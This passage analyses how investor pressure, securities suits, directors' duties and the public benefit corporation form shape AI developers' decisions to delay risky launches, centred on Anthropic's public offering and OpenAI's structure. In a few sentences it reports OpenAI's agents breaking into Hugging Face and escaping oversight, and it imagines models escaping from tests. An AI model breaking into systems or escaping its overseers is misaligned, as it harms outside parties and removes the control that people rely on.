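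Anthropic had already withdrawn its pledge to stop if it could not control its models' risks. It did so on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification is that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

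Anthropic amended its first filing a week later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, points out a new warning that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a passage from the original filing in which Anthropic says it may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened.

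### Can Anthropic afford to wait?

The amended filing gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, slightly above the figure first reported and 47% more than in the second quarter. An operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributes this mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term deals, which cost much more than long-term ones, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, its operating profit would have been about $1.4 billion.

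Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half is a poor measure of how its business was doing. Mowshowitz explains that the company's rising value forced it to revalue notes that convert into shares, and that its cash flow was positive. By his count, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

A company with that much cash can survive a short delay. The delay in the first section's example would cost Anthropic $2 billion, less than 2% of that cash.

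Anthropic's purchase commitments would make a long pause harder. Rijo reports commitments of about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is almost seven times the company's cash. Mills writes that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Customers, meanwhile, can cut their use quickly. These contracts give Anthropic's lenders and shareholders a strong interest in continued growth, and therefore in the company releasing new models on time.

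There is some ambiguous evidence of commercial pressure before the share sale. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in early September, Anthropic announced 85% fewer safeguard interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Its filters may simply have become better at recognising harmless questions. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, but it was limiting the release of its Astra model at the time, so plans for a public offering can't explain Anthropic's change by themselves.

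Investors have less information about other developers. Quartz (2026) reported in June that OpenAI planned a confidential filing. American rules let a company keep its draft filing private until 15 days before it starts presenting to investors, so a developer can be far along in the process without publishing any warnings.

SpaceX had already published a prospectus by then. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. SpaceX's shareholders are also investing in rockets and satellites. The merger of the two companies in February 2026 valued xAI at about a fifth of the combined company. At that share, a scandal that destroyed a tenth of xAI's value would lower SpaceX's by only about 2%.

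### Measuring the market's reaction

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's value. They first take a period before the news, often about a year, and estimate how the share usually moves with the market. The abnormal return on the day of the news is

AR = R − (α + β × M)

where

- R is the share's actual return that day;
- M is the return on the whole market;
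- α is the share's usual return on a day when the market does not move;
- β is how many percentage points the share usually moves when the market moves by one.

On 8 February 2023, Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% after journalists found a factual error in an advertisement for Bard, Google's new chatbot. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.1%. If α is 0 and β is 1.1, the market's fall accounts for 1.2 percentage points of Alphabet's drop, and the abnormal return is −6.5%. Alphabet was worth about $1.4 trillion, so that day's news cost its shareholders roughly $90 billion.

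Bard's error about a space telescope endangered nobody. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind. Managers might learn from such a drop in share price to check their advertisements, but they also learn that investors punish companies that lag behind their competitors.

Other well-known price moves are no easier to interpret:

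| Date | News | Share | Change | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2023 | Error in Bard advertisement | Alphabet | −7.7% | −1.1% |
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman | Microsoft | −1.7% | +0.1% |
| 26 February 2024 | Criticism of Gemini's historically inaccurate images | Alphabet | −4.5% | −0.4% |

Google had suspended Gemini's pictures of people four days before the fall in 2024, so the main news was already public. Investors may have been reacting to the continuing criticism, to doubts about Google's management or to something unrelated. Microsoft's fall in 2023 was no larger than many ordinary daily moves. A researcher who picks memorable days will also tend to find large falls, because people forget the incidents that didn't move the share price.

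There appears to be no published event study of safety incidents at frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the share prices of their listed partners are poor substitutes. If the break-in had reduced OpenAI's value by $50 billion, Microsoft's stake of about 27% would have lost $13.5 billion, which is 0.45% of a company worth $3 trillion. A researcher could not distinguish a fall of that size from the normal daily movement of Microsoft's share price.

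Research on cyberattacks gives a better idea of what to expect. Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues found in 2021 that companies lost a little under 1% of their value, on average, when hackers took customers' financial data, but had no significant loss from other attacks. Like the studies of pollution and fraud in the previous section, this suggests that investors respond when customers are harmed and may take their business elsewhere.

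Revenue news moved Anthropic's value by more than that even before its shares were listed. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied that the company lost about 4% of its value when its third-quarter revenue became known, according to Mowshowitz, although traders already expected a weak quarter.

### Suing over a false safety claim

Investors can sue a company over a statement about safety only if the statement was false or misleading and would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Courts usually treat a vague claim such as "we take safety seriously" as mere promotion, but evidence can disprove a specific claim, such as that the company tested a model for six weeks. A broken promise is fraud only if the company never meant to keep it or knew that it could not.

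Buyers who sue over a false claim in a registration statement do not have to prove that the company lied deliberately. The company's directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic's filing names 22 banks, according to Rijo, so each had a reason to check what the company said about its models. The banks had to make sure that the description was accurate, which is much easier than deciding whether the models were safe.

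For later statements, investors generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money because the truth came out. Shareholders therefore can't sue over an unsafe experiment that harms other people but doesn't lower the share price.

The clearest example of a suit over safety claims comes from coal mining. In 2010, an explosion at a Massey Energy mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Shareholders sued, alleging that Massey had misled them about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million.

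A case against Alphabet more closely resembles an AI developer keeping quiet about an incident. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, and did not tell the public. Alphabet told investors in its next reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed part of the investors' suit to continue, reasoning that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to settle the suit for $350 million. A separate class action by the users whose data was exposed settled for $7.5 million.

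That ruling gives a listed developer a strong reason to disclose known incidents, as Anthropic did with its four models. But the American rule requiring companies to report a material cyber incident within four business days mainly covers threats to their own systems and data. It might not apply if a developer's agents attacked someone else.

Shareholder suits over companies' statements about AI have so far mostly concerned exaggerated abilities. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy, counted 15 AI-related securities class actions in 2024, up from seven in 2023. Some suits involve safety. Shareholders sued Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools and stadiums, over claims about what the scanners could detect. Tesla's shareholders sued over statements about the safety and abilities of its self-driving software, but a federal judge dismissed their case in 2024. No court appears to have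 decided a securities suit over a frontier developer's safety claims.

Securities law can make a company more honest without making it safer. Anthropic could run a dangerous experiment without misleading investors if it described the danger accurately. Its long list of warnings also protects it, because a shareholder who has read about "catastrophic or existential risks" will struggle to claim they weren't warned.

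But the same warnings may help other people sue. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic tells investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The State of AI says a candid prospectus gives lawyers and hostile politicians a document conceding that the product may be catastrophically dangerous. Victims could use the warning as evidence that the company knew of the danger, but shareholders could sue if it were left out. A shareholder lawsuit is the more immediate risk for a company about to sell shares, so a public offering probably makes a developer more candid for a while.

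### Who pays when shareholders win?

Shareholders who win a securities suit are often paying their own compensation, as the legal scholar John Coffee objected in 2006. His objection applies most strongly to diversified investors such as pension funds.

Suppose a fund owns 5% of a developer and also bought 5% of the shares that the suit covers. The developer pays $400 million to settle, and the lawyers take a quarter. The fund receives 5% of the remaining $300 million, or $15 million, but as an owner it also bears 5% of the full settlement, or $20 million, so it loses $5 million overall. In the Massey case, another company had bought Massey, the mine's owner, before the settlement, so the buyer's shareholders paid for statements that Massey's managers had made.

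The objection that shareholders fund their own compensation is weaker for a public offering, where the company and its earlier investors received the buyers' money. Even when the objection holds, a suit can deter managers because they fear losing their jobs or answering questions under oath. But insurers usually cover directors' share of a settlement, and managers rarely pay anything themselves.

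### Votes on AI proposals

Of these methods, only voting lets investors object to harm that will never cost the company money. American shareholders who meet a modest ownership requirement can propose resolutions, although most are only advisory. In resolutions about AI, shareholders have usually asked for reports on subjects such as misinformation or the sources of training data, and have not tried to decide when a company may release a model.

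The founders of Meta and Alphabet have enough votes to defeat any shareholder proposal, including those on AI in 2025 and 2026. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control just over half of Alphabet's. In 2024, a proposal that Meta report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation won about 17% of the vote. Arjuna Capital, the investment firm behind it, calculated that this was more than half of the votes that insiders did not control.

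Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its votes are a better measure of investor opinion. In December 2024, a proposal for a report on how the company obtains AI training data won about 36% of the vote, which is high for a resolution that management opposes. None of the AI proposals at the three companies passed in 2025.

In November 2025, companies gained more freedom to keep shareholder proposals about AI off the ballot. The US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that its staff would stop reviewing most requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the coming season of annual meetings. A company that wanted to leave out an AI proposal no longer had to persuade the staff first, though it still risked a lawsuit.

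Diversified investors have a financial reason to care about harm to outsiders, because they own many of the companies that an AI accident would hurt. In the first section's example, a delay costing $2 billion cuts the chance of a $500 billion harm by one percentage point. If half of that harm would fall on other listed companies, the delay saves those companies $2.5 billion on average, which is more than it costs. An investor who owns the same percentage of every listed company would therefore want the developer to wait, even if no court would make the developer pay for the harm.

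This argument leaves out harm to people and small businesses, and the same investors also profit from the AI boom. Index funds compete by charging very low fees, so they have little money to spend on studying a developer's tests. Even if they did study them and decided that a launch was reckless, they would need enough votes to stop it, and at Anthropic the founders' special share alone would outvote them.

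## Whether company law requires directors to put profit first

Investors who want a developer to slow down seldom have enough votes to force it, but its directors can decide to wait at any board meeting. People often claim that company law forbids this because it requires the directors of an ordinary company to make as much money as they can for its shareholders, even if giving up revenue would protect people outside the company.

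The claim that company law requires directors to put profit first assumes that directors must run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit, that courts will enforce this duty, and that spending on safety conflicts with it. The first assumption, called shareholder primacy, broadly describes directors' duties in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. But courts rarely overturn ordinary business decisions for breaching those duties, and much safety spending protects shareholders as well as other people.

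### Ford, craigslist and Revlon

In 1916 the Ford Motor Company had nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds and could sell more cars than it could make. Henry Ford still planned to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, pay no special dividends and spend about $24 million on expansion. He said he wanted to employ more people and help them build up their lives and homes. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919) contains the most famous statement of shareholder primacy, that companies exist "primarily for the profit of the stockholders".

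The court made Ford pay a special dividend of about $19 million, but it did not make him raise his prices, and it refused to stop the expansion because judges "are not business experts". By the court's own figures, the price cut cost at least $48 million a year, so Ford kept the more expensive part of his plan.

Rhee (2023) calls the court's remark about profit gratuitous. Roe (2021) traces Ford's decisions partly to his company's monopoly and its need for cash to build a vast new factory. If Roe is right, Ford was less philanthropic than he claimed, and the case is a poor test of what happens to a company that really sacrifices profit. The ruling also came from a Michigan court, so it does not bind Delaware's courts.

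Delaware's clearest case concerns craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned most of the shares, and eBay owned 28.4%. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that kept eBay from buying more shares or selling its whole stake to one buyer. They said it would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. The judge, Chandler (2010), cancelled the plan in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. He admired their wish to serve communities, but held that directors of a for-profit company cannot use a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly rejects making shareholders wealthier.

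According to *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017), many commentators have taken the decision as proof that shareholder wealth is the only lawful objective of a for-profit company. The ruling was narrower. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements. He examined the poison pill more strictly than an ordinary business decision because directors can use such plans to keep themselves in power. He found that the two men had really wanted to punish eBay. He upheld another of their measures, which ended eBay's ability to choose a director by itself, after applying the more lenient test that courts use for most business decisions.

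The duty to shareholders is strictest when a board sells the company for cash. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the directors of a cosmetics company favoured one bidder partly because it had promised to support the value of notes the company had issued. Delaware's Supreme Court held that once the directors had decided to sell, they had to seek the best price for shareholders. Before that point, they could help other groups if doing so also benefited shareholders in some way.

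Suppose a reckless rival offers $100 billion in cash to buy an ordinary AI developer, and a careful rival makes an equally reliable cash offer of $95 billion. The developer's directors would have to accept the $100 billion. A year earlier, they could probably have spent $5 billion on safety without breaching any duty, because they could have expected the spending to make the company more valuable later.

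### Harm to the rest of a shareholder's portfolio

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that directors' duty of loyalty to shareholders should cover the shareholders' other investments. Most of Meta's public shareholders are institutions that own shares across the whole economy. He alleged that Meta had put users' engagement ahead of their safety, which raised its profits but harmed the economy and therefore these investors' other holdings. Laster (2024) dismissed the case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, holding that directors serve shareholders' interests only as investors in that company, not as owners of other companies, employees or members of the public.

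In the previous section's example, the developer's directors therefore have no duty to count the $2.5 billion that a delay would save other listed companies. The same reasoning applies to a risk of human extinction. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, cutting that risk by 0.1 percentage points raises the expected value of its shares by only $1 billion. Taken literally, the rule requires directors to count that gain but not the shareholders' interest in staying alive.

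Directors can still consider wider harm if it affects their own company. Laster notes that a company that becomes a pariah will not keep its value for long. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) raises the concern that Laster's broad language might obscure this freedom.

There is also a good argument against the duty McRitchie wanted. Laster cites the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that someone who owns several competitors gains if they all produce less and charge more. An investor with shares in every AI developer might support a joint slowdown because it was safer or because it ended a price war. Laster adds that founders who want directors to serve diversified investors can write that duty into the company's charter. He doubts that Delaware could impose it on everyone, because companies that disliked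 it could incorporate in another state.

### Would a court overturn a six-month delay?

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves before making a decision, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was best for the company. A judge then leaves the decision alone if it had "any rational business purpose". To overcome the presumption, a shareholder has to show, for example, that most of the directors had a personal interest in the decision, failed to inform themselves or acted in bad faith.

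Suppose the board of an ordinary Delaware company is considering delaying a model's launch by six months, which would cost $6 billion in profit. The directors estimate that an immediate launch has a 4% chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $200 billion in lost customers, lawsuits and new restrictions. More testing would cut that chance to 1.5%, reducing the expected loss by 2.5% × $200 billion, or $5 billion. Better test results would also help the company win contracts with banks and hospitals worth $2 billion in profit. The delay's expected benefit is therefore $7 billion, which exceeds its $6 billion cost.

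A shareholder might sue and produce an expert who thinks the tests will reduce the risk by only one percentage point. By that estimate, the tests are worth $4 billion, which is $2 billion less than the board spent on them. The court would not decide whose estimate was better. The shareholder would lose as long as the directors had informed themselves and honestly believed in their decision.

The board can best protect itself by making a record before it decides. The minutes should show that directors saw the test results and the revenue forecast, considered a limited release, and asked how reliable the estimates were. They should also record why the directors expect the company to be worth more if it waits, and when they will reconsider. Directors can include the benefit to the public, since helping others does not breach their duties if the company gains too. A director who also works for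 a competitor should not vote.

The board could not rely on the business judgment rule if it recorded that the delay would leave shareholders poorer, even in the long run, and that it chose the delay because the public matters more. The directors would be admitting that they were not seeking value for shareholders, so they could not claim the honest belief that the rule requires. Keeping quiet would make a breach harder to prove, but it would not make the decision lawful. If the directors invented a commercial reason, their emails might show that it was false.

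Even this admission might not lead to an early launch. A court can easily order a company to pay a dividend or cancel a poison pill, but it would be very reluctant to order the release of a model that the company's own staff thought unsafe. The six months would also probably be over before the trial.

Safety and shareholders' interests also conflict less often than the claim assumes. In the first section's base case, the delay cost shareholders only $0.4 billion more than it saved them. If testing cut the risk by 1.25 percentage points instead of one, the company would break even. Nobody can estimate the risk of a rare disaster to within a quarter of a percentage point, so honest directors could decide either way. The conflict is much harder to deny when the sacrifice is large and permanent, such as when a profitable company abandons its best product to protect people who will never sue it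 or buy from it.

### Do directors have a duty that courts seldom enforce?

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in a 2015 article that directors must, within the limits of their discretion, make shareholders' welfare their only end, and may help workers or the environment only as a means to it. Strine did not think this rule would produce good results by itself. He wanted stronger regulation of externalities, and feared that pretending companies were already free to pursue other goals would distract from the need for it.

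Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, also thinks that directors have a duty to maximise shareholders' wealth. He argues that the business judgment rule has courts abstain from reviewing business decisions because judges are badly placed to evaluate them and constant lawsuits would weaken boards. A board that gives away profit may therefore escape liability, but only as a side effect of the rule.

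Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, rejected this account. In a 2008 article she urged law schools to stop teaching *Dodge v. Ford*, because its remark about profit was not needed to decide the case and modern courts almost never enforce it. She thought a duty directors can satisfy by mentioning the long run is hardly a duty. Delaware's company statute offers her side only weak support. It allows companies to pursue "any lawful business or purposes" (as printed in Open Casebook's *The Role of Corporations in Society*), but Laster explains that "purpose" there means what the company does, such as running a toll road, not whom its directors serve.

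Einer Elhauge of Harvard argued in 2005 that managers have always had some discretion to sacrifice profit in the public interest. In his view, a court that lets them make long-term investments cannot reliably stop them from doing good at shareholders' expense, because it is hard to tell the two apart. He also thought the discretion was desirable, because managers hear from the neighbours of a polluting factory and may feel ashamed, while distant shareholders see only the profit. He accepted that the discretion would not cover giving away most of a company's value.

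Delaware's judges have since sided with Strine and Bainbridge on what directors are supposed to aim for, in the craigslist and Meta cases, but Stout and Elhauge are largely right about what directors can do in practice. All four would probably expect the six-month delay to survive a lawsuit. Their disagreement matters more for how candid a board can be and for the advice it gets. A director whose lawyer says that profit comes first may refuse to delay a launch, even though no court would have required the company to go ahead with it.

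### Can the same law punish too little safety?

Directors must also try in good faith to monitor central legal and safety risks. This duty of oversight is often called the Caremark duty, after a health-care company that paid about $250 million because employees had illegally paid doctors to refer patients. In the 1996 Caremark ruling, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. But he called a claim that directors had breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win (*Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

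A shareholder has to show that the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored what it showed (Mondaq, *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action*). Both require bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. The shareholder normally sues on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company for its own losses. If a model injures a stranger and the company never pays for it, there may be nothing to recover.

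Three cases show what courts look for. The descriptions of the two earlier boards come from the shareholders' allegations, which the courts had to accept as true at that stage.

| Case | Harm | What the board had in place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) | Contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people | No committee or regular discussion of food safety | Claim went ahead |
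| Boeing (2021) | Two crashes killed 346 people | No committee responsible for aircraft safety | Claim went ahead; settled for $237.5 million |
| Boeing (2026) | A panel blew out in flight; eight people had minor injuries | A safety committee and a report on safety risks at every board meeting | Dismissed |

In *Marchand*, Delaware's Supreme Court treated food safety as critical to a company that made only ice cream. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no regular way of hearing about them. In February 2026, the case became the first oversight claim to reach trial. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described the directors as likely to win, although their testimony about how they monitored warnings had surprised the court.

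Boeing set up its safety committee after two of its planes crashed, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision*. After a panel blew out of another Boeing plane in January 2024, shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had ignored dozens of warnings. The court dismissed the case in August 2026. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that repeated safety problems do not make bad faith easier to prove, and that thorough reporting to a board is not evidence of disloyalty. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* describes the ruling as stricter towards shareholders than other recent ones. Courts have let some claims proceed, including one in September 2025 over a drug company's compliance with federal rules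 (Bonadurer, in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*).

The duty of oversight requires directors to pay attention to danger, but it does not set how much danger they may accept. An AI developer's directors would risk liability if they had no system for learning that models had escaped from tests. If a safety committee heard about every escape, asked questions and then approved the next experiment, the directors would probably not be liable, even if the decision turned out badly.

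Ordinary business risk falls outside directors' duty of oversight. After the 2008 financial crisis, Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors for failing to notice the danger in risky mortgages. A Delaware judge dismissed those claims in 2009, reasoning that businesses have to take risks and that blaming directors for every bad bet would mean abandoning the business judgment rule. A developer's directors could similarly describe a lawful but dangerous launch as a business risk. A shareholder would reply that safety is as critical to a frontier developer as it is to an aircraft maker. That argument is harder to make because frontier developers have few of the detailed federal safety rules that applied to Boeing and Blue Bell.

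### Fines are not a price

Company law is much stricter about directors who knowingly break the law. In Delaware, directors are disloyal if they knowingly cause a company to break the law for profit, even if shareholders would gain. In a 2011 ruling on the coal company Massey Energy, the judge, Leo Strine, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Delaware's courts therefore reject the argument, made by some economists, that a company should violate a regulation whenever it can earn more than the penalty.

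Directors cannot lawfully choose to break the law for profit, which gives small fines more force. If skipping a test promised in its SB 53 framework would bring in $2 billion, a company that considered only money would skip it and pay the fine of at most $1 million. But if its directors knew of the violation and an accident followed, shareholders could try to make them repay the company's losses. The threat is weaker when no accident happens, because the company may have lost only the fine.

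SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act widen the duty of oversight. Previously, a board that let managers ignore an internal safety policy could defend this as a business decision. Now a departure from the published framework may be illegal, and a memo warning the board about it is evidence that the directors knew. But a developer can still weaken its framework first. In California, it doesn't need permission to do so, though it must publish any significant change and the reasons for it.

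It is less clear whether directors break the law by knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. Negligence law usually requires compensation after an injury and does not forbid the conduct beforehand. A shareholder who relied on negligence law alone would have a harder case than one who could cite a statute.

### Who can sue, and over what?

Most large Delaware companies have a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. State law has allowed these clauses since 1986, but they do not cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law. Directors who approved a dangerous launch after a hasty, incompetent review would therefore owe no damages, unless the review was poor enough to show bad faith. The clause equally protects directors who delay a launch for months because of a badly designed test. Courts often dismiss suits on this ground at an early stage. *Judge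 Dismisses Derivative Action For Failure To Plead Demand Futility* (Mealey's, 2026) reports one such dismissal by a federal judge in Delaware.

Delaware made shareholder suits harder in March 2025. Its amendments gave boards easier ways to protect deals with controlling shareholders from challenge, and limited which company records a shareholder can inspect before suing. The limit on records matters more for safety, because a shareholder with an oversight claim needs specific facts about what directors knew before the court will allow discovery. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) notes that shareholders still rely on inspected records for those facts.

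Under the amendments, shareholders can generally see minutes and the papers that directors received, but not emails, so an engineer's warning that never reached the board would usually stay hidden. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent, so keeping no record is a poor defence. In *Marchand*, the shareholders were also helped by minutes that showed no discussion of safety.

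Delaware was responding partly to companies that had left, or threatened to leave, for Nevada and Texas. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company require shareholders to hold as much as 3% of its shares before they can bring a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is incorporated in Texas.

Shareholders have begun to bring derivative suits over AI, but mainly about copyright and personal data. Apple's directors face a suit over training on copyrighted works (Law360, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). In November 2026 a shareholder sued 13 of Alphabet's directors and officers, alleging that they had adopted an unlawful strategy of training models on pirated works and people's voiceprints (Bot Mutiny, *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training*,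 2026). Two months earlier, a pension fund had sued Alphabet's directors over privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors*, 2026). The plaintiffs chose subjects where they could allege that the company broke existing laws.

By mid-2026, no Delaware court had issued a final decision applying the duty of oversight to AI governance failures, according to Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. There also appears to be no oversight suit over a frontier model's dangerous behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face would be an obvious subject for such a suit, because California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped. But OpenAI's shares are not listed, and its largest shareholders, the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, have so far not sued its directors. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026, but they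 generally cannot bring a derivative suit over anything its board did before they bought their shares.

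## Public benefit corporations and who can enforce their purpose

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company probably breach their duty if they knowingly leave shareholders poorer to protect the public. In 2013 Delaware created the public benefit corporation, which gives directors more freedom to do so, and Anthropic and OpenAI Group have both adopted the form. Their directors can put safety ahead of revenue and say so in the minutes. If they choose revenue instead, the statute lets only shareholders challenge them, and a court would probably side with the directors.

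### The duty to balance

Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit, the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Reducing harm counts as a public benefit, so making AI less dangerous qualifies. The statute does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest.

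Under Section 365, directors who have tried to strike a balance satisfy their duties to shareholders if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself create a conflict, so a director with $1 billion in stock may vote on whether to launch a product.

Directors of a public benefit corporation who fail to balance the interests the law requires them to weigh face little personal risk. Unless they had a conflict of interest or the charter is stricter, the failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, so the usual charter clause shielding directors from damages covers it. A shareholder who won a suit would usually get a court order but no money.

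Under the same section, directors owe no duty to the people who are meant to benefit. Anthropic's purpose refers to all of humanity, but being a beneficiary doesn't entitle anyone to sue its directors for neglecting that purpose. A hospital harmed by Anthropic's model could still sue the company for negligence, as it could sue any other developer.

Section 366 requires a report to shareholders at least every two years. The report must give the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the results and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The board chooses the objectives and standards and judges the results itself. It does not have to publish the report or let an outsider check it, though the charter can require both. A developer that releases a new model every three months could release eight models between reports.

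### The price of a lawsuit

Under section 367, shareholders can enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so $2 million is enough at any listed company worth more than $100 million.

Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so 2% of the company would be $35 billion. The $2 million threshold is about one share in every 875,000. Large pension funds can easily meet it, and so could 200 people holding $10,000 of shares each.

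OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders need the full 2% to sue. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that campaigned against the company's plans, values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion. At that price, 2% was worth $10 billion, and only a few investors could meet the threshold alone. The threshold would fall to $2 million if OpenAI listed its shares.

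Ordinary Delaware companies have no such minimum shareholding by default, according to the legal textbook site H2O, so the owner of a single share can bring a derivative suit. The minimum for PBCs applies only to claims about balancing, so a small shareholder could still accuse Anthropic's directors of failing in their duty of oversight.

Only shareholders can use section 367, which excludes most users, the victims of an attack and the attorneys general who have sued OpenAI. California's case against OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face break-in relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, which do not require the state to own stock. Not For Private Gain objected to OpenAI's original plan for a typical PBC partly because only shareholders could have acted if the company grossly disregarded its mission.

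A safety charity could buy $2 million of Anthropic's shares so that it could sue if the board later acted recklessly. But an investor might also sue because the board had been too cautious, since the board must weigh shareholders' financial interests too. Courts would apply the same lenient test to both suits.

### Two boards make opposite decisions

Suppose two PBCs have each finished a model and are considering a three-month delay. Waiting would cost shareholders $3 billion, after counting the lawsuits and lost business it might prevent. It would postpone $8 billion in benefits to the public, such as faster medical research. Each company's safety team estimates that the delay would reduce expected harm to outsiders by $20 billion.

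Board A accepts the estimate and waits, because the $20 billion gain from waiting is larger than the combined cost of $11 billion. Board B thinks its safety team has overestimated the harm by a factor of two. That would make the gain $10 billion, which is less than the cost, so it launches. Both decisions are lawful if the directors studied the evidence and had no conflict of interest. Board B's decision might be lawful even if it accepted the $20 billion estimate, because the statute does not require directors to value a dollar of harm to outsiders as highly as a dollar of profit.

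| Decision | Ordinary Delaware company | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, knowing that shareholders will be poorer overall | Probably a breach | Lawful |
| Launches after weighing harm to outsiders | Lawful | Lawful |
| Launches after considering only the company's own risks | Lawful | A breach, but usually without damages |

The PBC form therefore gives a cautious board real protection. It does much less to restrain a board that wants to launch, which could probably meet the requirement by discussing a few pages on public risk before voting. The requirement still has some value, because someone has to write those pages and the directors cannot later claim ignorance.

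Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who all advised Anthropic on its structure, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form "allows" a board to pursue profit and the mission together. The statute requires balancing, but "allows" fairly describes how it is likely to work in practice.

OpenAI's charter goes further than the statute. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. Delaware's attorney general obtained the same commitment, according to Delaware News (2025).

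If Board B ran OpenAI, it would have to ignore the $3 billion cost to shareholders. It would compare $10 billion in avoided harm with $8 billion in postponed benefits, and delay the launch. But it could still launch if it honestly thought that the public would gain $11 billion from having the model sooner. OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, so its directors can count the good that a model does as well as the harm.

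The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. A price cut or a large computing contract might not count, although either could increase the pressure to release the next model early.

### What the companies say they are for

Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found in copies of the company's Delaware filings that the first version, from 2021, ended instead with "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

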